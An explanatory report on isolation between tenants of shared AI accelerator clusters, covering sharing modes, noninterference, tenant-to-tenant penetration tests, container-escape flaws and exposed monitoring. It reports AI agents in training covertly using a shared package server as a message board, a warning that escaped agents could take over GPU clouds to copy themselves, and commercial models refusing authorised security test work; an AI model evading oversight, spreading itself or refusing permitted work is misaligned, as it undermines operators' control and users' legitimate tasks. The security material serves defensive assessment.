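# Isolation assurance for shared AI accelerator clusters

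## How accelerator clusters are shared, and what isolation means

An accelerator is a processor built for parallel arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or one of Google's tensor processing units. Almost all large AI models are trained and run on accelerators. Operators install them in clusters of many servers, often with eight accelerators each, joined by a fast network and run by common software. The hardware is expensive and few users can keep a whole cluster busy, so operators usually divide it among several tenants. A tenant is any customer, team or workload that the operator must keep separate from others sharing the cluster.

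The operator of a shared cluster keeps tenants apart with isolation boundaries, mechanisms that should stop one tenant from reading, changing or disrupting what belongs to another. A boundary can be a circuit, a program, or just a correct line in a configuration file. Isolation assurance means justified confidence that a stated boundary holds, based on evidence that someone else can examine. Tenants can gather little of that evidence alone. For example, a bank that rents eight GPUs can't see who had them last week or who is using the other ports of the same switch.

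### The path of a job and of a request

When an engineer at tenant A wants to train a model, she submits the job to the control plane, the software that schedules work, assigns machines and stores the cluster's permissions. In many clusters this is Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and supervises containers (programs packaged with the files they need) across many machines. Tenant B's jobs may well go through the same scheduler and permission database. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for cluster operators, recommends a separate control plane for each tenant but allows several control planes to run on the same physical hosts.

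The scheduler picks servers, and a container runtime on each one starts the job. Containers on the same server share an operating-system kernel, so many operators run them inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor can run several VMs on the same hardware. The VMs still share the server's physical memory. According to Red Hat, which sells software for such platforms, the hypervisor uses a hardware unit called the IOMMU to confine each GPU to the memory of the VM that owns it.

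The job then reads its training data from a storage system that often serves every tenant, and its GPUs exchange partial results. GPUs in the same server use direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. Traffic between servers goes through network cards into the fabric, the high-speed network that links a cluster's accelerators and servers. The card may be a data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processor and operating system and often enforces the separation between tenants.

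Network separation can fail even when every switch is configured correctly. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy*, a design guide from the network equipment maker, gives each tenant a separate routing table on the switches. It also describes a server where one tenant's GPU can reach two network cards, one of which is connected through another tenant's routing table. Unless someone restricts the job to the correct card, its traffic can leave on the other tenant's network.

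While the job runs, a monitoring system collects utilisation figures, job names and error logs, often for all tenants in one database. When the job ends, the server goes to another tenant.

A user's prompt to a finished model arrives over the front-end network, which connects the cluster to the internet, and reaches a model server, the software that receives requests, groups them and runs them through a model. If tenant A rents the whole model server, it shares only the layers already described with other tenants. If the provider sells access to one model by the token, prompts from A and B can be processed in the same batch and the same process. Their intermediate results may also share a KV cache, a store that saves the server from reprocessing text it has already seen. Only the server's own bookkeeping then separates the two prompts, since no circuit or operating system kernel keeps them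 apart within the process.

Red Hat sorts these boundaries into hardware, fabric, scheduler and virtualisation. It says most production failures come from a mismatch between layers rather than from hardware limits, but gives no count to support this. Juniper's network-card example is one clear case of such a mismatch, in which the GPU assignment and the switch are both correct but the tenants' traffic still mixes.

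### Six ways to share

*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how cloud operators serve language models, describes a trade-off between packing tenants densely onto hardware and being able to prove that they are isolated. The table is ordered roughly from least dense to most dense.

| Way of sharing | What tenants still have in common | The isolation boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | Fabric, storage, monitoring, often the control plane; the machine itself, one tenant after another | The physical server, plus switch, DPU and storage settings |
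| Dedicated GPUs in virtual machines | All of that, plus the server's processor, host memory, hypervisor and possibly the links between its GPUs | The hypervisor and the IOMMU; a partition of the GPU links |
| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | One physical chip with its firmware and power supply; the GPU driver too, if tenants run in containers | Circuits that reserve compute units, cache and memory for each partition |
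| Time-slicing | The whole GPU: compute units, caches, memory capacity and bandwidth | A separate address space for each GPU process |
| Shared containers | The host kernel, container runtime, GPU driver and usually the network interface | The kernel's separation of processes |
| Shared model server | One running program, its copy of the model, its batches and its cache | The program's record of which data belongs to which request |

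The arrangements in these rows can be combined. For example, a tenant may hold a MIG partition inside a container, and a break in either boundary can be enough to compromise isolation.

NVIDIA's MIG feature divides one GPU into hardware partitions, each with its own compute units and memory. The MIG user guide (NVIDIA, 2025) uses an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory as its example. In MIG mode, the chip has eight memory slices of 5 gigabytes and seven compute slices. An administrator combines these into up to seven GPU instances, each with its own ports on the chip's internal crossbar, second-level cache banks, memory controllers and address buses. A workload that floods its own instance's cache should therefore not affect the cache of any other instance.

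Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* page goes further and calls the memory and compute of each instance "fully separate". That is too strong for the whole chip, since Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found a pool of hardware counters shared by all partitions of one NVIDIA model and passed signals through it. The phrase can also mislead about memory, because an administrator may subdivide a GPU instance into compute instances, which, according to NVIDIA, have their own compute units but share the parent's memory and copy engines. Two tenants who each have "a MIG device" could therefore have separate GPU instances or share one, and a claim about MIG has to specify which.

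Red Hat's warning that MIG tenants share the GPU driver applies to containers on one host. If the operator instead uses NVIDIA's virtual GPU software to put each partition in a VM, each tenant has its own guest driver. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that this option does not exist for NVIDIA's Arm-based systems.

Time-slicing lets several workloads take turns on one whole GPU, without separate memory partitions. An administrator can configure one GPU to appear as, say, four, and Kubernetes assigns these replicas to different containers. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives much the same warning. However, NVIDIA's MIG guide lists a distinct address space and fault isolation among the properties of every GPU context, the GPU's equivalent of a process.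 This probably means that one process cannot directly address another's memory, but neither has capacity or cache reserved for it. The two NVIDIA documents are hard to reconcile on crashes, so a tenant who needs to know whether one workload's crash can affect another should want a test.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, a closely related method, runs several processes on the GPU at once instead of in turns. It protects each process's memory from the others, but *Flex-MIG* (2025), a paper on scheduling work across MIG partitions, points out that the processes share cache and memory resources and so can interfere with one another.

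Dedicated machines remove most of these questions. NVIDIA ranks them as the option with the strongest isolation within a server and the highest cost. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a study of companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, reports that the leading AI laboratories take whole machines and generally allow the operator only read access to their systems. Tenants with dedicated machines still share the fabric and storage.

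### What can fail

Isolation covers confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality fails when tenant B learns something that belongs to tenant A, such as model weights, a customer's prompt or the hours when A is busy. Integrity fails when A's data or results change without A's consent, which can happen without an attacker. *LLMs in Cloud* describes faults in a single compute unit that spread into other tenants' workloads and corrupt intermediate values without raising any hardware error. Availability fails when B's activity slows or stops A's work.

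Clearing residual data is a separate requirement from isolating running tenants, because it can fail while every boundary between them holds. Residual data is whatever stays in memory, on disk or in firmware after the operator has taken a resource from a tenant. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe memory, erase local drives and return the firmware of every device to a known good state before the next tenant arrives. Checking whether an operator does this requires inspecting the machine after a handover, because watching two tenants run side by side won't reveal it.

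### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a strict definition of perfect separation, called noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, describes one domain as noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. For a cluster, this means nothing tenant A does changes what tenant B can observe.

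Real machines are noisy, so a useful version compares probabilities. Let *a* and *a′* be any two ways in which tenant A might behave, and let *b* be any way in which tenant B might behave. Let *O* be everything B has observed up to time *t*: results, error messages, and how long each operation took. Noninterference from A to B then requires, for every possible observation *o*,

$$P(O_{\le t} = o \mid a, b) \;=\; P(O_{\le t} = o \mid a', b) \qquad \text{for all } a,\ a',\ b,\ t .$$

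This follows the definition in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, which credits it to Gray and Syverson. The condition covers A's behaviour throughout, not just the secrets A held at the start. *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2026), a paper on verifying such properties, explains that some authors use a weaker version that protects only the initial state, and that a system can satisfy it while leaking what happens during execution. Tenants on a cluster submit new work all day, so the weaker version would leave most of what they want to hide unprotected.

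The equation can fail when a GPU is time-sliced. Suppose B repeatedly runs a task that needs 10 milliseconds of GPU time, and the GPU divides its time equally among active processes. The task takes about 10 milliseconds when A is idle and about 20 when A is running one process. The probability that it finishes within 15 milliseconds is therefore close to one when A is idle and close to zero when A is running. B can use this difference to tell when A is working, without reading any of A's memory.

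That is a side channel, an unintended signal, such as timing, that reveals something about a tenant who is not cooperating. If A cooperates, the same delay becomes a covert channel, an unintended path that two parties use to send information across an isolation boundary. A could run to signal a one and stay idle to signal a zero. Covert channels matter when an operator has cut a workload off from the outside and something inside it tries to communicate anyway. They don't have to involve subtle timing. Nanos and colleagues report that AI agents in training at OpenAI in May 2026 discovered they could write files to a shared server for software packages and began using it as a message board.

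To satisfy the equation, a shared machine would have to give every tenant a fixed portion of compute time, memory, cache, bandwidth and power, and withhold that portion from everyone else even when the tenant was not using it. The operator would then lose most of the reason for sharing, which is that one tenant can use what another leaves idle. Actual accelerators also have small shared components, like the counters mentioned above, that no administrator can divide. Dedicated machines in a shared cluster do not satisfy the equation either. If B requests eight servers and the control plane responds that none are free, B has learned something about the other tenants.

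Noninterference is the standard for comparison, and practical claims are weaker than it by some stated amount. A provider might claim that B cannot read the contents of A's memory, or that B can learn no more than a stated number of bits per second about A. How much leakage to tolerate is a judgement on which informed people disagree. The dispute over the signals that Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported across MIG partitions, for example, is largely about what MIG should guarantee. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue, partly because it regarded the leak as coarse-grained.

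In the form above, the equation protects A's secrets from B, and B's results and speed from A's actions. Swapping the names gives the same protections in the other direction. The equation does not cover everything in the previous section. For example, a faulty chip that corrupts B's results at the same rate whatever A does would still satisfy it.

### Who the other tenant might be

Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* page distinguishes teams sharing a cluster within one organisation from customers of a vendor. Teams usually trust one another to some degree. They often have direct access to the cluster's controls and run workloads that need to communicate. The main worries are a colleague who deletes something by mistake, a job that takes more than its share of resources, and an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. Sensible permissions, quotas and network rules address much of this risk.

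Customers may be competitors or may have signed up with a stolen credit card, so the operator has to assume that one of them came to attack the others and has months to try. In the vendor model that Kubernetes describes, customers never touch the cluster, but this fits only part of the AI market. A customer who buys model access by the token can send text and time the answers. A customer who rents servers often has full administrator rights on them, as Nanos and colleagues observe, and can therefore load any software and probe the network card from the inside. A boundary that stops a customer who buys tokens may not stop one who rents servers.

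Sharing a cluster within one organisation is also riskier than it used to be. OpenAI's agents were running internally, on tasks its own staff had set, and it took no malicious colleague for them to start using the package server in ways nobody had planned. An organisation that runs capable agents therefore has reason to treat some internal workloads as it would treat an unknown customer's.

### The parts of an assurance claim

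"Our platform provides secure multi-tenancy" is not something anyone can check. Even the industry's terms "hard" and "soft" multi-tenancy have, as Kubernetes concedes, no single definition. A claim that someone can check has five parts:

- **The claim itself:** which boundary holds, against which kind of failure and which attacker.
- **Its scope:** the hardware models, software versions, sites and sharing methods it covers.
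- **The evidence:** what somebody did and what they found, in enough detail for another expert to judge.
- **The assessor's independence:** who did the work, who paid, and who chose what they could look at.
- **The date:** when the evidence was true.

For example, an operator could say, "In June 2026, an outside firm with administrator rights inside one VM tried for ten days to read the memory of a neighbouring VM on our H100 servers running driver version X, and failed." This claim is far narrower than the slogan and much more useful.

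For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth between April and July 2026. They worked for a research company, not the providers, which supports their independence. But the providers supplied the clusters, and a cluster prepared for a reviewer may differ from one that a customer gets. Their automated checks cover only what a customer can test from inside a cluster, so they interviewed providers and users about the rest. The test dates matter because operators keep changing their clusters. A new driver can fix a vulnerability or introduce one, and Red Hat notes that where tenants share a host kernel, the change reaches all of them at once.

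Several kinds of evidence can support a claim that tenants are isolated. In a penetration test, authorised attackers try to break a system's defences within agreed limits, and a failed attempt shows only that those people did not get through in the time they had. A configuration check compares network, storage and machine settings with values that experts consider safe. To measure a hardware leak, researchers run a known workload in one partition and record how much an observer in another can infer about it. In a fault test, testers deliberately crash or corrupt one tenant's work and check whether a neighbour's is damaged. To test a shared model server, they send requests under different identities and check whether the answers or response times for one contain traces of another. A formal proof establishes that a model of the isolation software has some property, such as noninterference,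 for every input. Attestation is a signed report from hardware stating what firmware and software it has loaded. It identifies the software but does not show that the software isolates tenants. A certificate records an auditor's judgement that an operator meets published requirements, and its value for isolation depends on whether those requirements mention accelerators.

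## Penetration tests from a tenant's position

The most direct way to test whether one tenant can reach another is to rent two parts of a cluster as an ordinary customer, under separate accounts, and try to get from one to the other. AppSec Labs, a security-testing firm, tells clients that access to more than one tenant is the most important thing they can give it. A tester with only one account who gets past a boundary ends up in another customer's system, which she has no right to explore. If her attempt fails, she can't tell whether the boundary held or there was nothing on the other side.

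### How a tenant-to-tenant test runs

Before testing begins, the tester needs the provider's permission and a written agreement covering the accounts, machines and dates, the techniques to avoid, and whom to call if something breaks. Microsoft's standing rules for testing its online services are a useful model. Under these rules, testers may create trial tenants to examine cross-tenant scenarios. They may also try to break out of certain shared containers, but must stop as soon as they succeed. They may not use other people's credentials, test denial of service, or exploit a flaw beyond a first proof that it exists. If they come across someone else's data, they must stop, report it and delete what they have.

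These limits protect other customers but reduce what a test can show. A tester following Microsoft's rules learns almost nothing about availability, because they may not try to crash another tenant's workload. They also cannot establish how far an intruder would get after the first success, so the damage they demonstrate is a minimum.

Few neoclouds, the companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, have a standing invitation for outsiders to test their systems. Nanos and colleagues know of only one, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The rest offer a contact address at best. At least one other provider has a policy that allows some testing. In July 2026 the security company Lava published work on server management controllers, small computers that let an operator control a server remotely. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*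 (2026), Lava tested two addresses at a US GPU provider whose published policy permits tests of internet-facing systems. BTW Media reports that Lava recovered the factory-format passwords, did not log in, and told the provider, which fixed the exposure. Lava could therefore show that the controllers were open to intruders without entering them, though only for two machines.

The tester sets up tenants A and B and plants a marker in B, such as a file containing a long random string. If she can later read that string from A, she has crossed the boundary without touching anyone else's data. She usually needs the provider's help with placement, because if A and B are on different servers, a container escape from A won't lead to B even when the boundary on A's server is broken. She should therefore record whether the two tenants shared a server, switch, storage system or control plane during each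 attempt.

From tenant A, the tester lists everything she can see, including machines, workload names, network addresses, storage volumes and dashboards. vCluster, whose software gives each tenant of a Kubernetes cluster its own control plane, writes in a guide for providers that a tenant should see only its own machines and none of the platform's agents among its workloads. An unfamiliar hostname in the list of machines is a leak, and she can use it to decide where to look next.

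She then compares the installed drivers, container tools and firmware with the versions in which vendors fixed known flaws, and compares the settings with the vendors' advice. This takes minutes, but the evidence is indirect. Linux distributors often fix a flaw without changing the main version number, so software that looks outdated may already be patched. Software that is up to date can also still have unsafe settings, which a version check won't detect.

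NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for AI clouds, is a fair guide to which boundaries the tester should try to cross. It requires hard separation of networks, data, computing and control planes, a restricted network for management controllers, and wiping of machines between tenants. While both of her tenants are running, the tester can test everything on that list except wiping.

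| Boundary | Attempt from tenant A | Sign of failure | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control plane | List machines, workloads and stored credentials beyond A's own | B's names or marker appear | Permissions that someone grants later |
| Server | Run a harmless container that tries to gain rights on the host | It leaves a mark outside the container | Flaws that nobody has published |
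| Tenant network | Contact B's machines and the agents running on them | Anything of B's answers | Routes from other racks or sites |
| Management network | Contact the servers' management controllers | Any controller answers | Routes that start elsewhere in the provider's network |
| Storage | Open B's volumes with A's account | A can read the marker file | Copies and backups on other systems |
| Monitoring | Query the database behind A's dashboard | B's measurements come back | Keys that other tenants hold |

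When an attempt succeeds, the tester stops, gives the provider the steps to reproduce it, and agrees with the provider on a date after which she may publish. Once the provider reports a fix, she repeats the attempt, because the provider may be wrong that the problem is gone. According to AppSec Labs, a test of online software usually takes one to three weeks, depending mostly on the number of roles, layers of tenancy and connected systems.

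### The SemiAnalysis tests of April to July 2026

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research company, tested neoclouds in roughly this way. They examined 32 clusters at 25 providers in depth and gave lighter tests to many companies that rent out only single machines. In earlier rounds, they had mainly checked whether software was up to date. They started this round the same way but moved to full security audits during the four months, so the 32 clusters may not all have had the same examination.

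The testers' customer-side tool identifies whether it is running on a Kubernetes cluster, a single VM or a bare-metal machine, and compares the installed software with a list of minimum safe versions. These checks take a few minutes. The full programme, which also covers performance and simulated hardware failures, takes days and needs at least four servers. The testers' security work went well beyond the tool, but they developed no new attacks. They used publicly known flaws, some more than three years old, and checked for settings that a competent operator would have corrected.

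The testers also used AI models to write test programs. The strongest commercial models often refused to help, even though the providers had authorised the work. The testers wrote most of the code by hand or with open-weight models, one of which sometimes produced false positives or programs that did not behave as intended. They had another model check this code against a fixed rubric. Such errors hardly matter for a finding demonstrated on a live cluster, but they would matter more in a count of findings.

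The results fall into four classes. In the mildest, the testers obtained metadata about other tenants through open management controllers, monitoring dashboards with excessive rights, storage servers that failed to enforce permissions, storage reachable from outside its proper network, and faults in the front-end network and the fabric. In the second, they escaped from containers or VMs and gained administrator rights on a shared server. In the third, they could read other tenants' data, including at public model-serving endpoints. The fourth is a single case of remote code execution across tenants, in which one tenant could run its own programs on another's machines. The customers whose information was exposed included banks, telecoms companies, universities, AI laboratories and one national intelligence agency.

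Each provider had 90 days to fix a problem. Nanos and colleagues say that every problem was fixed in time, and that in each case they either received written confirmation or verified the change themselves. They don't say how often they relied on written confirmation alone. When a provider was slow or hostile, they informed its customers, prospective customers and investors. A testing firm paid by the provider would find it hard to apply that kind of pressure.

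### Old software, missing network rules and exposed node services

The worst case involved a provider that used the open-source version of vCluster in Shared Nodes mode, in which each tenant has its own control plane but their workloads run on the same servers. The testers began by listing what they could see from inside their tenant, which included the names that other tenants had given to parts of the cluster, the labels on its machines and the physical resources of the hosts. They could tell from this that servers were passing between tenants without being reinstalled, so they investigated further.

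All the software on the cluster was more than two years out of date, including the component that installs GPU drivers and tools on every server. The provider also did not enforce a default-deny network policy, which blocks traffic between workloads unless someone has explicitly allowed it. Every server's kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts and stops containers, was reachable from the public internet.

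Together, these faults gave the testers three possible routes to other tenants' credentials and to remote code execution, though an auditor who looked at each fault separately might have called it minor. The testers built one of the routes in an afternoon, asked the provider for a second tenant of their own, and ran their code there. They don't specify which faults that route relied on, so a reader can't tell whether fixing any single one would have stopped it. The demonstration is still strong evidence, because it crossed a real boundary between tenants on a production system.

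Another tenant on the same infrastructure sold the public access to open-weight models. Nanos and colleagues point out that an intruder in that tenant's systems could have read customers' prompts and altered the model's answers. Many developers let AI agents automatically run commands from such answers, so a failure of isolation between two tenants of a GPU provider could put hostile code on the laptop of someone who had never heard of that provider. The testers describe this as a possible consequence and did not demonstrate it.

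They chased the provider several times over a few months before it fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its maker's recommendations.

vCluster replied eleven days after the article came out. In vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026), the company accepts the findings and blames the provider, which it says had ignored the documentation. Shared Nodes, it explains, suits teams within one company. A separate control plane does nothing to stop a container escape on a server that two tenants share, so a provider with outside customers should use the company's Private Nodes mode, in which each tenant has its own machines, and should give each tenant its own network as well.

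The technical point is right, and vCluster is a useful second source because SemiAnalysis contacted it before publication and it helped the provider change its design. But vCluster also has a commercial interest, since Private Nodes is central to what it sells to GPU clouds, and its reply promotes another of its products for setting up the machines. The account of the provider ignoring the manual may also be incomplete. vCluster says Private Nodes became generally available only in August 2025, so if everything on the cluster was more than two years old in mid-2026, the provider's installed version probably did not include the mode it should have been using.

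In June, vCluster (2026) advertised that SemiAnalysis's criteria for GPU clouds named its product, quoting the requirement as "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". It told providers that if they built on vCluster, they would already meet the hardest security criterion when they were evaluated. The provider in this case was running vCluster and would have met that requirement, read literally. By September the criteria, as vCluster then quoted them, specified Private Nodes and ruled out Shared Nodes. A cluster can meet a requirement that names a product and still let one tenant run code on another's machines, so the requirement needs to state the boundary and how to test it.

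### One credential for every tenant's measurements

At another provider, the fault was in the monitoring system. The testers received a dashboard built with Grafana, a program that displays measurements, and it showed someone else's machine alongside their own four servers. They reported this, and the provider corrected the display.

The other tenant's machine no longer appeared, so a routine retest would have stopped there. The testers also checked how the dashboard got its data. It queried Prometheus, the database of measurements from the whole platform, with a key that could read every tenant's records. The provider separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed, so anyone who used the key directly could see what all the other tenants were doing.

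The records included live GPU utilisation, storage use by directory, project names, request counts from model servers, and measurements from firewalls and switches, much of which would interest a competitor. As far as the article describes them, they contained no prompts or model weights. Some identified resellers' customers, who may not have known which company ran the hardware. Asking operators whether they enforce tenancy in the data itself or only on the dashboard, as vCluster does in its reply, would have exposed the fault.

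Nanos and colleagues queried the database to find out what the key could access, and got back records for every tenant, including the intelligence agency. Microsoft's rules would have required them to stop at the first record belonging to another tenant. A tester can establish the key's reach less intrusively by searching for a measurement that she has planted in tenant B. The provider can also inspect the key's permissions without reading anybody's data.

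### A container flaw that outlived its fix

The container findings mainly concern CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the host server's GPUs. (CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued security flaws.) Before a container starts, a helper program from the toolkit runs on the host with full administrator rights. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that this program accepted settings from the container image, which the tenant writes. A tenant could therefore make the program run code they chose and take control of the host, along with everything other tenants were running there.

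Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025 at a hacking competition in Berlin. NVIDIA published an advisory and a fixed version in July. The advisory, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), lists data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 on the usual severity scale.

Wiz had disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024. It says that comparable flaws had also given it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, which both run AI workloads for customers. It had also examined the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts models, and SAP's AI service. After both toolkit flaws, Wiz concluded that nobody should rely on containers as the only barrier between tenants. Edera, which sells an alternative, discusses the 2024 flaw in *A Critical NVIDIA AI Vulnerability and The Principle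 of Isolation*. It says that cloud providers generally use stronger barriers between their own customers, but that a customer running an AI service on top often separates its users only with containers because that is cheaper.

A year after the fix, Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable machines. Besides checking version numbers, they started a container holding a harmless program that would leave a record if the privileged helper ran it, then looked for the record. At several providers, the program escaped its container.

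The reason the flaw remained is only partly clear. Nanos and colleagues report that a handful of the providers they tested monitor security bulletins automatically, while most patch on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. But a monthly cycle would have delivered this fix by August 2025, so some hosts must have been on a far slower schedule or on none. Tenants who rent only a container can't update the toolkit, because it sits beneath the containers. One low-rated provider was also running an outdated version of Docker, a widely used container program, with a different flaw that could let a malicious container gain administrator rights on its host.

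The containers that the testers escaped were running inside VMs, so the testers gained administrator rights over the VM but not over the physical server. The hypervisor would still have protected tenants in other VMs, but not any tenants whose containers shared the same VM. The result supports having a second boundary, because the failure of the first did not expose the whole server. However, the testers didn't try to break out of the VM, so the result is not evidence of how strong the second boundary was. Their summary lists VM escapes among the findings, but the article doesn't describe any in detail.

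### How far to trust the campaign

SemiAnalysis earns its money from research on the industry it tests, and providers quote its GPU cloud ratings in their advertising. In September 2026, for example, CoreWeave announced its top rating in a press release that included praise from SemiAnalysis's founder. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025), the first edition of the rating, stated that no client payments depended on particular ratings or comments. That rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but the company still gains readers when its findings are alarming and influence when providers adopt its tool and criteria.

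There is some evidence that Nanos and colleagues resist pressure from providers. After an earlier round, one provider's marketing team twice asked for a sentence about visible endpoints to be removed or softened. Nanos and colleagues corrected a date but kept the finding.

The larger weakness is in how the article reports the results. It doesn't name the providers behind the worst cases, which is reasonable while others may have the same faults but prevents anyone from checking the accounts. It also doesn't give the number of the 25 providers that failed each test, referring to "multiple providers" in one place and "a handful" in another. Its last part is open only to paying subscribers. The title states that most neoclouds are bad at security, but the article gives no count that would establish "most". *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) later provided ratings for 77 providers,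 but these combine security with matters such as price and reliability, so they can't supply the missing numbers.

The direction of any sampling bias is also unclear. Providers that agree to a test may be more careful than the rest, but one provider blamed a missing network key on rushing to hand over a cluster before it had finished commissioning it. Azure did well on one set of version checks, but the same team found its NVIDIA driver below the minimum version in environments they tested.

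The campaign does show that these failures happened at real providers with important customers, and that testers could find them with public information. At least one large buyer has a similar impression. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said he had found only one neocloud whose tenant isolation was strong enough to consider for his customers' work, as Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A 'Good Day' For Neoclouds* reports, though he didn't publish his tests either.

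### Monitoring services open to the internet

Lava examined the monitoring problem from the public internet rather than as a tenant. In four scans between March and May 2026, it searched for DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that publishes a GPU's model, utilisation, memory use, power consumption and errors. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* reports that more than 2,000 servers, with over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, responded without requiring a password. Lava also found 12,096 servers that published details of their high-speed network adapters through a similar tool, Node Exporter.

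Many of the cases in these figures involved tenants publishing their own data rather than failures of tenant isolation at GPU clouds. The largest group was on machines at the provider Voltage Park, with 71 public copies of DCGM Exporter and 672 of Node Exporter. Voltage Park said that its customers had installed all of the DCGM Exporter copies and most of the Node Exporter copies, and it contacted those customers.

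Still, customers are not solely responsible. NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds rule out public internet access by default, so a provider that followed them would have blocked the traffic until the customer asked for it. Yakir Kadkoda, Lava's chief technology officer, said in Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* that customers often don't know "exactly what they're inheriting or exposing".

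NVIDIA had also made a mistake. About a quarter of the exposed hosts had debugging pages open to anyone, and enough simultaneous requests could exhaust the tool's memory and crash it. The load could also slow AI workloads on the same server. Lava first suspected careless operators, then found the same behaviour in NVIDIA's official, unmodified version. NVIDIA published the flaw in July as CVE-2026-47483, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists with a severity of 8.2, and current versions disable the debugging pages by default. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* had already described the same weakness in debugging pages across the wider family of monitoring tools that includes this one.

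A scan of this kind covers far more machines than a penetration test can, and it doesn't need the provider's cooperation. But it finds only what outsiders can reach. Unless the database was also open to the internet, a scan would have missed the monitoring key that could read every tenant's data. A scan also doesn't show who opened a port. Lava could attribute the Voltage Park exposures because Voltage Park told it who was responsible, and a reader has to trust the company's account.

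### What a clean result is worth

If a tester in tenant A reads the marker in tenant B, isolation between the two tenants failed on that cluster on that day. Interpreting a test that finds no such failure requires some arithmetic.

Suppose that, before the test, there is a 30% chance that a cluster has a serious flaw between tenants, and that the test would find such a flaw 70% of the time. (Both numbers are invented for illustration.) Out of 1,000 such clusters, 300 have a flaw. The test catches 210 of them and misses 90. The other 700 have no flaw and pass. So 790 clusters get a clean result and 90 of those are flawed, which is about 11%. In general, if *p* is the chance of a flaw beforehand and *d* the chance that the test detects one that exists,

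$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{clean result}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)} .$$

This assumes that the testers investigate false alarms until they can dismiss them, so that a sound cluster always passes.

The clean result lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 30% to 11%, which is useful but far from proof that there is none. The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the initial probability were 60%, the same clean result would lower it to 31%. If the initial probability were 30% but the test would find only one flaw in five, a clean result would lower it only to 26%. For a flaw that a tenant has no way of observing, the detection probability *d* is zero, so a clean result leaves the estimate unchanged.

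Both numbers are hard to obtain. A provider can estimate *d* by planting faults in a test cluster and counting how many the testers find. To estimate *p*, it would want to know how often comparable clusters fail, but Nanos and colleagues have not published that rate.

Sample size also limits *d*, even for an excellent tester. Suppose 5% of a provider's servers, scattered at random, have a wrong setting, and the tester rents four servers. The chance that at least one of the four is affected is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. She would need to rent 45 to reach 90%. Small tests are therefore much better at finding design faults, which affect every server, than faults in individual machines.

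A second test helps if it can find flaws the first would miss. A test by another team with its own methods and the same 70% detection rate would lower the remaining risk in the first example from 11% to about 4%. Running the same tool again on an unchanged cluster would leave the risk near 11%, because the tool would miss the same flaws.

All these figures describe the day of the test, and a newly published flaw can make them outdated. SemiAnalysis updates its list of minimum versions daily for this reason. The figures also don't measure how hard an attacker would look for flaws the tester missed. In September 2026, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that AI agents that escape their operators' control will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?*. Such agents could keep searching for flaws long after a three-week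 test had ended.

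## Checking networks, storage and reused machines

Much of the separation between tenants depends on settings on switches, storage servers and network cards. With the operator's help, an assessor can read those settings for the whole cluster, including the many machines that a penetration tester never rents. She also needs to check the separation from inside a tenant's environment, because a setting that seems correct in a file may not do what the operator expects.

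### How a fabric separates tenants

On Ethernet, the oldest method is the virtual LAN, or VLAN. A switch labels each frame with a number and delivers it only to ports assigned that number. The label has 12 bits, so one network can hold about 4,000 VLANs, too few for a large cloud. The newer VXLAN wraps the tenant's frame inside an ordinary packet and adds a 24-bit number, enough for about 16 million virtual networks. Engineers call these virtual networks the overlay and the physical network beneath them the underlay. A tenant should be able to send traffic only within its own part of the overlay. Nanos and colleagues found storage set up so that customers could reach the underlay, and front-end networks that used neither VLANs nor VXLANs.

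Isolating a single tenant can require many correct settings. In one of Juniper's examples, a tenant receives two servers with eight network cards each, and each card in a server connects to a different switch. The operator has to create a routing table for the tenant on all eight switches and assign sixteen ports to these tables. If one port stays in a previous tenant's table, one GPU is on the wrong network while the other fifteen work normally, so a test has to cover every card, not just every server. For laboratories, Juniper also suggests environment variables that set which card a job uses. A tenant who controls the job can change these variables, so they prevent accidents but not attacks.

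In InfiniBand, the other common fabric in AI clusters, a central program called the subnet manager configures the whole network and assigns every port to one or more partitions. Each partition has a partition key, or P_Key, which NVIDIA compares to a VLAN number. Servers can't choose their own partitions, and the hardware checks the keys, so administrator rights on a server should not help a tenant leave its partition.

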